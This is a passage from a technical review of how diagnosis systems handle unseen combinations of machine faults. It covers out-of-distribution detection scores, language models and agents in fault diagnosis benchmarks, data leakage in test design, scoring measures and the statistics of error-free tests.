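This perfect result is weak evidence about new combinations of known faults, because the training data contained no inner-ring damage. Each of the three conditions also came from a single bearing, so the detectors may have recognised a new bearing instead of a new combination. When the same researchers treated the cage fault as the unfamiliar case, their best method averaged only 75.5%, because the cage fault's features overlapped with those of the outer-ring fault. A partly masked combination would be difficult for the same reason.

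*Broad zero-shot diagnosis for rotating machinery with untrained compound faults* (2024) also screens for combinations before naming them, so that the classifier does not mistake them for a familiar single fault. It screens using permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs of a signal are, calculated at several resolutions. Three consecutive values can occur in six orders, such as "lowest, highest, middle". The entropy is 0 if only one order occurs, as in a signal that always rises, and reaches its maximum, log 6, if all six are equally common. A second stage then compares the cases flagged as possible combinations with descriptions of each combination.

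Recognising that a fault combination is unfamiliar seems to be easier than identifying it. If Xu, Kong and colleagues' system had only needed to hand over the unseen combinations, it would have failed on about 4% of them instead of 17%.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores have a basic flaw: they don't measure whether a case comes from outside the training distribution. A distance score measures whether the case has unusual features, and a probability score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

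In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then shown dogs. It had not needed to learn any features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another experiment tested 14 image classifiers with limits that accepted 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the classifier's outputs, including energy and the highest probability, these limits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

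The same argument applies to fault combinations. If a network trained to tell single faults apart discards the only sign of a second fault, no score calculated from the remaining features can recover it.

Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies. The models in an ensemble come to agree as they are trained on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar cases still exist. An extra "anything else" label works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar cases that later occur. This objection is less serious for combinations of known faults than for entirely new faults, because engineers can build artificial examples of combinations from single-fault recordings. However, if the rule for combining the recordings ignores masking, it will produce no masked examples.

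A different criticism concerns what users want from a score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best possible OOD score is the ratio

p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

One score compares how likely the readings are in unfamiliar and familiar cases. It does not depend on what the classifier predicts, so it cannot show whether the prediction is wrong. One study tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, which made it possible to estimate how much of each method's error a perfect predictor would have avoided. Some methods that ranked near the top for one purpose ranked near the bottom for another. It concludes that researchers should state which decision a score is meant to support.

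In the distance example, the detector can refer a correct diagnosis to a person and accept a wrong one. Suppose a multi-label classifier reports fault 1 when the first feature exceeds 0.5 and fault 2 when the second does. At (1, 1) it correctly reports both faults, but the distance score flags the case. At (1, 0.1) it misses fault 2, and the score accepts the case. Engineers might still want a person to check the first case, since the classifier was right only because the faults' effects happened to add.

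Better training can answer part of the criticism. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proposes guiding the classifier's training with a second network, the "teacher". In tests with one type of classifier, it reports better average results for all eight scores it compares. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 13.9% of images from other domains, down from 25.6%.

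New classes from the same domain remained much harder to detect. Used alone, the teacher network with the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images of new classes from the same domain. An unseen fault combination is closer to a new class from the same domain, because it comes from the same machine and sensors as the training data.

Another answer is to check how the parts of a case fit together. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that existing image detectors miss new arrangements of familiar parts. Detectors that summarise the whole image rely on a few prominent features, and detectors that judge small patches separately find each patch familiar. Their score therefore has two terms:

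score = shift in the appearance of the parts + α × inconsistency between the parts

The weight α sets how much the second term counts. A cup may have parts that resemble those of a basket, but its handle is in the wrong place for a basket. For a machine, the second term could measure whether the sensor readings still have their usual relationship to one another, much as a residual does. The term would help only if the second fault disturbs that relationship.

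### What a flag is worth

A flag does not show what is new about a case. In the distance example, a severe form of fault 1 at (2, 0) and the combination at (1, 1) are both 5 spreads from the nearest centre. Simani (2026) describes an engine diagnosis system that deliberately rejects both faults of an unseen size and cases with too little evidence. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found the same limitation in image detectors, whose scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but overlapped heavily for different kinds of unfamiliar image.

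Most flags may also be false if fault combinations are rare. Suppose one case in 100 is a combination, and a detector misses 4% of combinations and wrongly flags 4% of the other cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it would flag 96 combinations and 396 others, so about four flags in five would be false alarms.

A flag can still trigger a safe fallback, such as slowing the machine or calling an expert, and prevent a technician from acting on a confident but wrong label. But it does not identify which part a technician should replace, or which sensor or valve an automatic controller should stop using. Those decisions require a diagnosis, or at least a list of possible ones. A consistency-based system could supply that list for the flagged cases, but it would never receive a masked combination that the detector accepts as a single fault.

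## Language models that reason about faults

A crew that receives a flagged case still needs a list of possible diagnoses, and a large language model may be able to supply one. It learns by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text, so its training is inductive. But when engineers give it a manual, a wiring diagram and some readings, it can write out an argument from them. For example, it can conclude from the rules of the lamp circuit and the voltmeter reading that the switch is stuck closed and the lamp is broken, even without a record of those two faults occurring together. It also doesn't need a fixed list of labels.

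This resembles deduction, but the way the model produces text doesn't ensure that each step follows from the last or that the argument covers every possibility. How much that matters depends on what the model is used for.

| Job | What the language model produces | What another program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a manual, schematic or fault tree | A diagnosis with an argument for it | Little, unless the argument is in a formal language |
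| Proposing causes | One or more candidate faults or combinations | Whether each candidate fits the readings |
| Requesting measurements | The next sensor, log or test to look at | Whether the result could separate the remaining candidates |
| Combining evidence | One diagnosis based on several sources | Whether it beats the best single source on past cases |
| Writing a model for a logical solver | A formal description of the system | Whether the description is consistent, but not whether it is true |

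Even reasoning from good written knowledge is difficult. A fault tree breaks down a failure of the whole system into failures of its parts. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) presents 126 such trees, averaging 140 nodes each, in a text format that language models can read. The best open-source model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 41.40% of the tasks.

*S2S-FDD* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial sensor readings into words for a language model. The model can then output a diagnosis, a request for further variables or "uncertain". The General Diagnostic Engine calculated which measurement would leave the least uncertainty, whereas this system leaves that choice to the language model.

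Having the language model write a system description for a solver offers the strongest guarantee. A solver that finds all the conflicts can list every minimal diagnosis, by the hitting-set result restated in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026), but the list is complete only relative to the language model's description. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) collects common mistakes in such descriptions and tests for them automatically. One test checks whether an "or" should be inclusive or exclusive. Suppose a manual states that a dark lamp means a broken lamp or an open switch, and the language model writes the "or" as exclusive. The solver, following this description correctly, will reject the combination of a broken lamp and an open switch, which it should find.

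*Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) uses a language model with access to documents to build an executable model of how a system functions. This could save a lot of labour, since gathering and understanding information took up most of the work in the Canon printer project.

### A language model with a specialist's answer

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested how well seven language models combine evidence. Three of its five datasets contain bearing vibrations, one comes from a simulated chemical plant called Tennessee Eastman, and one comes from a machine that etches metal on semiconductor wafers. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8.

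The main test used 150 runs of the chemical plant, 25 for each of six classes. Each model received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and descriptions of the candidate faults, and had to choose one class. Kim asked every question twice to see how often the two answers differed. A third request added the prediction of a specialist, a logistic regression classifier trained on other runs of the plant.

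| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, average of seven | 64.67% |
| Language model with the specialist's answer, average of seven | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Either of the two separate answers, chosen with hindsight | 92.76% |

The specialist's answer helped the language models, but the specialist alone still did better on average. The main problem was that the models often did not adopt the specialist's correct answers. In 295 of the 1,050 answers, the specialist was right and the unaided model was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of these. In 99 others, the model was right and the specialist was wrong, and the model changed its correct answer in only 15.

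These totals combine models that responded to the specialist in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of them, but it kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh both sources left average accuracy at 76.1%, and reminding them of their earlier answers lowered it to 72.2%. The main test used a low reasoning setting. When Kim raised it for four of the models, their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points, but their accuracy with the specialist's answer rose by only 2.2.

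Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough mistakes for the language models to correct, so the gap between 83.33% and 92.76% may be smaller elsewhere. The bearing results were mostly inconclusive. Of 22 comparisons with the stronger single source, the combination was clearly better in one and clearly worse in three.

Each case had one label from a fixed list, so the study measures how well language models combine evidence, not whether they recognise unseen combinations. This format also prevented the models from naming two faults, which is their main advantage over a multi-class classifier. A language model that directs existing diagnostic tools will have the same limitation as the classifier if it must still choose a single label.

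### New fault types and scattered records

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, tested a language model on faults left out of its specialised training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to direct the diagnosis of cloud software, using 23 tasks with 11 types of fault. Of the 63 test tasks, 48 involved 15 new fault types, and the other 15 tasks involved types from training.

| Task | Number of tests | Success before training | Success after training |
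|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Identify the root cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the system | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Localisation fell by about one task in 22, which could be chance, but it certainly did not improve as detection did. Yang and colleagues explain that rough signs of trouble are enough to detect a fault, while locating it requires identifying the exact component. The trained model also explored more, so it found several anomalies and then confused them.

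Their model scored 42.9% overall, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 41.3%, but the choice of test tasks put Claude at a disadvantage. The training tasks came from those Claude had solved, so the test included all 37 tasks in the full benchmark that Claude had failed.

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that an agent can find only by joining several records. An agent is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. The tests use factories built in the computer game Factorio, with one hidden fault at a time and a set of old maintenance records. In a "chain" task, one record shows that machine B stopped when A failed, and another shows that C stopped when B failed. If C stops now, the agent has to join the two records and inspect A. In a "conjunction" task, the agent has to combine a past repair, a production plan and a current reading. In an "elimination"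 task, the records omit the type of fault that is present, so the agent has to rule out the types they describe.

The language model generates general rules and possible causes, and a symbolic checker compares each cause with the current readings. The checker marks a cause as refuted if a reading contradicts it and as confirmed if all the required readings support it. If a reading is missing, the cause stays open. This table compares the system in the largest factories with the strongest competitor, which uses rules written in ordinary language. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off.

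| | OntoAct | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chain tasks repaired | 82.4% | 23.5% |
| Conjunction tasks repaired | 100% | 90.9% |
| Elimination tasks repaired | 91.7% | 100% |
| All tasks repaired | 90.0% | 65.0% |
| Unsuccessful repairs per task | 1.6 | 17.8 |

Combining a language model with a checker helped most where the agent had to work out a chain of dependencies. However, the checker can only test causes that the model proposes, and in 4 of the 36 tasks in medium-sized factories, the model never proposed the true fault. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, raised the repair rate in those factories from 83.3% to 100%.

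Neither experiment required an agent to diagnose two faults at once. The 15 new types in the cloud test were new kinds of fault, and the conjunction tasks combined pieces of evidence about a single fault.

### Several faults at once

Few tests from 2026 inject two or more faults and require a language model to find them all. Two benchmarks for agents that keep cloud software running come close.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems built on live systems. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and an agent called Stratus with either Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of all the problems.

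Some of the problems are metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. Each has two interacting causes. In one, a bad setting makes programs clear their memory far too often, while a separate limit restricts their computing resources. The limit produces no error message, so an agent has to look for it. No agent identified both causes in any of these failures. Most found the bad setting and missed the limit. Codex found the limit in only one run, and in that run it dismissed the other cause as a side effect.

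A deductive system with a weak fault model could make the same mistake. The model allows a badly configured program to do anything, so that program alone would explain the overload, and the minimal diagnosis would leave out the limit. To find both causes, the system would need a model of how load and capacity interact.

Other problems contain two independent faults, but Clark and colleagues give no separate score for them. A diagnosis can also pass without including every component involved, because this is only one of the nine yes-or-no questions that another language model uses to grade it.

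In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults an hour into running software, so that around six were active at any time. They compared ten methods and tested nine of them with each of two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The best method located 49.1% of the faults, and none repaired more than 2.4% before the faults ended. A fixed script with no language model located 36.4% and had the second-best overall score.

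The best method used fixed rules to group the alerts, then a language model to diagnose each group. When the language model also had to group the alerts, it located 39.8% of the faults.

These scores count each fault separately, so they are higher than scores for complete diagnoses would be. If an agent had an independent 49.1% chance of locating each of six faults, it would locate all six only 1.4% of the time. But the agents had very little time, because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. One agent repaired 0.6% of faults in these runs, compared with 50% in shorter runs with five faults that stayed active and 18.3% in runs with ten. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

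Neither paper reports results for the newest models. Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models and acknowledge that more capable ones were available. Clark and colleagues mention that two newer commercial agents, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, have used their benchmark, but give no scores for them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what today's best models could do, especially since a stronger model made such a difference in the simulated factories.

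### Deduction without a guarantee

The best argument for language models is that they can use knowledge missing from sensor recordings. If the manual for machine B states that fault 1 halves the signal at sensor 2, a language model can apply this fact to a pair of faults that nobody has recorded.

Language models also do well when much of the evidence is text. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares them with statistical methods on cloud failures. In 33 cases where the evidence was in logs, traces and events, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67%, while two statistical methods scored 15% and 6%. In 34 cases of overloaded resources, which show up in ordinary measurements, a single request to Luna scored 65% and the better statistical method scored 62%.

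Training can also improve a language model's ability to recombine what it has learned. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to transform strings of text in several steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, taught the models to combine familiar operations in new ways. But if this training had left out an operation, training on that operation alone did not repair the gap, and the models needed examples that combined it with others. Whether the same is true of faults is an open question.

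A language model can drop a correct diagnosis without a valid reason. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examines runs in which agents blamed the wrong component. In 84% to 95% of them, the agent had considered the true cause before settling on something else. By contrast, a consistency-based system removes a diagnosis only when its system model and the observations contradict it. The agents also tended to name a fault after its most prominent symptom, which is a problem when one fault masks another.

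Clark and colleagues found that agents often stopped at the first plausible anomaly. This is a particular problem for fault combinations, because the first fault found is real and the diagnosis therefore looks complete. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports a similar problem in software repair, where 8 of 30 failed repairs were partial fixes, often because the model had not found all the faulty places in the code.

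Asking a model for more faults is not a complete remedy, because it may then report faults that do not exist. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Patel and Bogahawatta, 2026) included false reports of faults among 200 network problems. The three agents tested made errors ranging from constant over-diagnosis to giving no answer.

Another remedy is to run several analyses separately. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the software of self-driving heavy vehicles, ranking a cause higher if several language-model analysts reached it independently. On 12 past incidents, the system located the faulty file more often than a single agent did. But if every analyst misses the same fault combination, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain.

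Language models therefore bring deduction into a learned system most convincingly when they propose causes or write the model, and a separate program decides what to reject. Even then, the list of diagnoses may be incomplete because the language model left something out. When a language model makes the final decision, engineers should test it like any other classifier. None of the experiments described here tested a solver on two simultaneous faults using a model written by a language model.

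Such a test would also need faults that were not described in the language model's training text. Developers rarely publish all of that text, so outsiders can seldom confirm that a combination is new to the model. Yang and colleagues left their 15 new fault types out of the additional training, but Qwen3-14B's earlier training text may have described them. Tian and colleagues used public software and call memorisation "a live risk", which they reduced by writing new faults. Whether a correct diagnosis came from memory or reasoning matters because the next combination may not be described in any text, though an operator may not care about the difference when the diagnosis is correct.

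## Testing a diagnosis system on combinations it has not seen

A language model's training text may already contain a test combination, a problem that Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They avoid it by showing the model all the examples and asking for a program that reproduces them, so no combination has to be new.

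Even a classifier trained from scratch can score highly through memorisation because of data leakage. Leakage occurs when a flaw in how researchers collect or divide their data creates clues that will be missing when the system is in service.

### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Every bearing has small peculiarities that affect its vibration. Researchers usually cut each recording into many short segments. If segments from a bearing with a damaged inner ring appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can label the test segments correctly by recognising that bearing's peculiarities, even if it can't detect the same damage in another bearing.

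Vieira and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% when researchers used stricter splits that mostly kept training and test bearings apart. The classifiers may have relied on memory, but they also had fewer bearings to learn from because some were set aside for the test. To separate these two explanations, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. The table gives the average AUROC on data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) and Paderborn University. Guessing would score 50%.

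| Test recordings | CWRU | Paderborn |
|---|---|---|
| Last part of the recordings used in training | 100% | 98.6% |
| Same bearings under a new operating condition | 100% | 86.9% |
| New bearings | 63.2% | 54.3% |

Each CWRU network learned from only three recordings, one for each type of fault. It diagnosed the same three bearings perfectly under other loads but did only slightly better than guessing on new bearings. The new bearings also had damage of a different size, which may explain part of the drop. On a more varied dataset from the University of Ottawa, the score fell less, from 99.9% on the last part of the training recordings to 87.3% on new bearings.

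Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

Leakage can also make the wrong method look best. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When tested on bearings from the training data, logistic regression exceeded that limit and seemed better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was better when the training data included at least four bearings.

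The problem also occurs outside bearing diagnosis. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, studied 5,542 training runs of 38 programs that train neural networks, each run with an injected fault. A classifier had to name one of four types of fault from the first five rounds of training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the four types, was 0.469 when runs of the same program could appear in both training and test data. It fell to 0.279 when Jahan tested it on programs absent from the training data, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

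Jahan then checked where the advantage on familiar programs came from. The same measurements could be used to identify which of the 38 programs was running with 62% accuracy, against 2.6% for guessing. In a version with six types of fault, Jahan shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that they no longer matched the actual faults. Accuracy dropped only from 47% to 41%, when guessing would give 17%. Each program had its own usual mix of faults, so a classifier that recognised the program could often guess the label.

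Such a test can also mislead engineers about what to measure. In a related task, extra measurements raised Jahan's AUROC on familiar programs from 0.874 to 0.897, but lowered it on new programs from 0.858 to 0.612. *Deep4ge* (2026) also holds out whole programs, and its scores for naming one of seven types of fault are similarly modest. A random forest scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on four measures, compared with 0.14 or less for guessing.

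### Holding out a combination

Suppose a laboratory has recorded 20 faults singly and in some pairs, and wants to know how well its classifier would handle an unseen pair, such as faults 1 and 2. It has to keep every recording of that pair, at every load and severity, out of the training data. It should also leave out triples that include the pair, because they show how the two faults affect each other. But each of the two faults has to stay in the training data, alone or with other faults. Otherwise, the test would measure how the classifier responds to a new kind of fault.

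The test should also use machines that the classifier was not trained on. A laboratory might train it on recordings of a bearing with one damaged part, then damage a second part and test it on new recordings of the same bearing. Vieira and colleagues do not count reusing a bearing as leakage if its label has changed, because a classifier that recognised the bearing would give the old label, which is now wrong. However, a classifier with a separate output for each fault would still get the first fault right this way, so half of a correct diagnosis may come from recognising the bearing.

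Accuracy usually falls on new machines even for familiar faults, so a low score on a held-out pair may not be due to the new combination. To estimate the effect of the combination, the laboratory can train one model on single faults and some of the pairs, then test it on two groups of new machines, one with pairs from the training data and one with pairs that were held out. The difference between the scores estimates how much accuracy falls because the combination is new. Since some pairs are hard to diagnose even after training on them, the laboratory should repeat the test with different pairs held out. Deleting all combinations from the training data, as in the HUST experiment, also reduces the number of training bearings, which could itself lower accuracy.

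The same test should include healthy machines, single faults and combinations, with one list of possible answers. Otherwise, the classifier never has to choose between a pair of faults and one of those faults alone, and many of the zero-shot systems' mistakes were in making that choice.

A severe fault can hide a mild one, and a test that always pairs faults of equal severity would not reveal this. If each fault has three levels of severity, each pair has nine versions, and the test should include those with one mild and one severe fault.

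The laboratory should look for pairs of faults that mask each other and score them separately. If a pair, such as the broken lamp with the stuck switch, gives exactly the same readings as a single fault, the fair test is whether the system keeps the pair on its list of possible diagnoses.

The developers need to choose alarm thresholds and other settings using held-out combinations that are separate from the test combinations. Some researchers who built zero-shot and open-set systems used the test combinations for this. Vieira and colleagues made a similar separation for the Ottawa bearings, tuning each method on five ways of dividing the bearings and measuring its performance on 100 others.

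### Combinations that are new only in name

A combination that is absent from the training data can still require nothing new from the model. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can inflate a test score. They trained small language models to apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. They then tested the models on sequences that were absent from training.

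Models trained only on final answers got 70% to 100% of the new sequences right in some tests and none in others, depending on the operations. Sorting a string does not change which letter is most frequent, so sorting and then finding the most frequent letter gives the same answer as doing these in the reverse order. A model that has learned one of these sequences can answer the other without combining the operations. When the operations were random letter substitutions, no two sequences had the same overall effect, and accuracy was 0%.

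Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this by controlling how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 70% when all of them did and 4% when none did. The 4% result used a strict rule, which counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same answer for at least 1% of inputs. When the rule instead required agreement on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% on test sequences with no equivalent in the training data, so partial equivalents were enough to invalidate the test.

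Suppose a benchmark asks which part a mechanic should replace. A bearing with inner-ring and ball damage needs replacing, and so does one with inner-ring and outer-ring damage. A classifier trained on one of these pairs could get the other right by learning that a badly vibrating bearing needs replacing. That may be good enough for the mechanic, but the answers are too coarse to show whether the classifier can recognise a new combination of faults.

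Learned models can still combine what they know in some cases. Models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to write out every intermediate result handled new sequences of the same length almost perfectly, even with the random substitutions. Their accuracy fell as the test moved operations to positions, or next to neighbours, that had been rare in training. The score therefore depends on which combinations are held out. If one pair is held out at random, both of its faults still appear with many other partners in training. Holding out every combination that includes fault 1 is a harder test, and it is closer to the situation of a workshop that has only recorded that fault alone.

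### New operating conditions

A demanding test may include no fault combinations. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* reports 99.40% accuracy on ten bearing datasets that were mixed and split at random. The researchers then held out one operating condition at a time, usually a particular speed and load. Accuracy was above 80% for 17 of the 26 conditions, and the lowest was 54%.

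They attribute the poor results mainly to speeds and loads at the edge of the training range, but that does not explain all of them. In one dataset, with speeds from 20 to 80 revolutions per second, accuracy was 63% at 65 revolutions per second and 57% at 40, which is well inside the range.

Some of the test bearings were probably also in the training data, because each Paderborn bearing ran under several conditions and holding out one condition leaves recordings of the same bearings under the others. In any case, the model could output only five classes: healthy or one of four single faults.

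*Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) comes closer, with a test on software made of many small services. For each type of failure, the researchers trained on 60% of the services in which it had occurred and tested on the other 40%, so each test case paired a familiar type of failure with a service where it had not appeared in training. Two existing methods became significantly worse, mainly because they could not interpret alerts that were absent from training. But each case had only one failure, so the test did not cover failures that mask one another.

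### Which score to report

Suppose a test has 100 machines and ten possible faults. Fifty machines are healthy, 40 have one fault and ten have two. Three invented systems diagnose them:

- System A is right about every healthy machine and every single fault, but finds only one fault in each pair.
- System B names six of the pairs correctly, misses one fault in two pairs and rejects the other two pairs as unfamiliar. It also rejects five of the other 90 machines and is right about the rest.
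- System C rejects all ten pairs and nine of the other machines, and is right about the rest.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-fault accuracy (correct yes-or-no answers on machines it did not reject) | 99.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Exact match, all machines | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| Exact match, pairs only | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Pairs with a missed second fault | 100% | 20% | 0% |
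| Pairs rejected | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Other machines rejected | 0% | 5.6% | 10% |

Per-fault accuracy is nearly useless here because a system that called every machine healthy would score 94%, since most of the ten answers for each machine should be "no". Exact match is stricter because it requires the whole set of faults to be right. But its score over all the machines barely separates System A, which never reports a pair of faults, from System B, which reports most of the pairs. The difference appears only when the results for pairs are listed in a separate row.

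The last three rows matter because the errors have different consequences. If a system misses a second fault, the machine goes back into service after an incomplete repair. A rejection takes up an expert's time, so System C could be the safest of the three if an expert is always available and the most annoying if not.

Blended scores hide these differences. *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) uses a score from a 2024 competition:

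Z = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × precision + 0.2 × recall + 0.2 × F1

Precision is the share of reported faults that are present, recall is the share of present faults that the system reports, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If accuracy meant exact match and all the faults were counted together, System A would score about 91%.

Partial credit can have the same effect in real tests. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a small language model had to name the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. On two software systems absent from its training, it scored 50.9% and 38.2% when partly correct answers counted, but it got all three right in at most 10.7% of cases.

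### How many combinations a test covers

Software engineers have long had to test programs with too many combinations of input values to try them all. In combinatorial testing, they choose tests that cover every possible combination of values for each small group of inputs at least once. A set of tests has strength 2 if it covers all the combinations for every pair of inputs, and strength 3 if it does so for every triple.

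In *Model-Based Diagnosis Meets Combinatorial Testing For Generating an Abductive Diagnosis Model*, Pill and Wotawa (2018) apply combinatorial testing to faults injected into a simulation, then turn the observed effects into rules for diagnosis. An earlier version of their method injected one fault at a time, so it could not reveal how faults interact. For 20 components that are each healthy or faulty, it takes 21 simulations for each set of inputs, including one without faults.

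Their small example has three yes-or-no variables. Four tests are enough for strength 2, while testing every combination takes eight. If the variables are faults, the four tests cover the healthy machine and each of the three pairs of faults.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of possible faults. For 20 possible faults, a well-chosen set of only eight tests has strength 2, but each test would contain ten faults on average. Few workshops will see such a machine, and a wrong diagnosis would not show which faults had interfered with one another. The method suits simulations that run quickly better than the final test of a classifier, because that test needs machines with exactly two faults.

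Twenty faults can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A laboratory that has tested 40 pairs has covered 21% of the pairs and none of the triples. If it instead tested 40 triples, no two of which shared a pair, it would include 120 different pairs, but always with a third fault present. Coverage is lower when severity is counted. If each fault has three severity levels, the 190 pairs have 1,710 versions, and testing 40 pairs in one version each covers 2.3% of them.

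Pill and Wotawa cite research suggesting that strength 6 might be enough to reveal all the faults in a program. That research is about software, and gearbox faults may not follow the same pattern. Coverage also measures only which combinations a laboratory has tested, so a classifier that got all 40 tested pairs wrong would have the same 21% coverage as one that got them all right.

### What an error-free test proves

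Suppose a classifier diagnoses 300 unseen fault combinations without an error. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. That probability falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. One error in the 300 trials would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

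Independent trials are hard to obtain. The Ottawa test sets of Vieira and colleagues contain up to 240 one-second stretches of vibration, but these come from only 24 recordings of eight bearings. If a classifier made no errors, the limit on its error rate would depend heavily on whether each stretch, recording or bearing counted as a trial.

| Unit counted as a trial | Number | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
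|---|---|---|
| Stretch of vibration | 240 | 1.2% |
| Recording | 24 | 12% |
| Bearing | 8 | 31% |

The 1.2% figure is far too low, because stretches from one recording are so alike that a classifier will usually get all of them right or all of them wrong. The same applies to repeated recordings of one combination. If 300 error-free recordings come from ten combinations, and the classifier either recognises a combination every time or never does, the laboratory effectively has ten trials and the upper limit is 26%.

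Jahan allowed for this kind of dependence by resampling whole programs instead of single runs when calculating the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the fall of 0.190 is 0.053 to 0.258. This is wide for a study with thousands of runs because those runs come from only 38 programs.

The limit also applies only to the kind of cases the laboratory drew its trials from. Laboratories tend to test pairs of faults that are easy to create and leave out those that might wreck the machine. If all 300 trials came from the 40 pairs the laboratory could record, they would set no limit on the error rate for the other 150.

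## When a learned diagnosis can be trusted in a safety-critical system

How much the untested combinations matter depends partly on how often they occur. Suppose a machine has 20 components, and at any inspection each is faulty with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability of exactly one fault is 20 × 0.001 × 0.999^19, or 1.962%. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.981%. The probability of two or more is the difference, 0.019%, so about 1% of faulty machines have more than one fault.

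Now add one shared cause, such as a leak that drips onto two neighbouring components. It occurs with probability 0.001 and disables both.

| Per million inspections | Independent faults only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with any fault | 19,811 | 20,791 |
| Machines with two or more faults | 188 | 1,188 |
| Combinations as a share of faulty machines | 0.9% | 5.7% |

A classifier that correctly diagnosed every fault that occurs alone and misdiagnosed every combination would be right about 99% of faulty machines without the leak and 94% with it. But the leak also makes the combinations more predictable. With the leak, more than 80% of them consist of faults in exactly the two components under it, so recording that pair would cover most combinations. A laboratory that can make only a few recordings should therefore look for shared causes before it picks pairs at random.

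### One cause, several faults

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components. Such a failure is most dangerous when the components are supposed to back each other up. One fault can also cause another, as when the amplifier's short circuit burned out a transistor in the stage before it.

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan involved both. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. The plant had plenty of backup equipment, but much of it stood where the same wave could reach it. Without power the cooling failed, the fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded.

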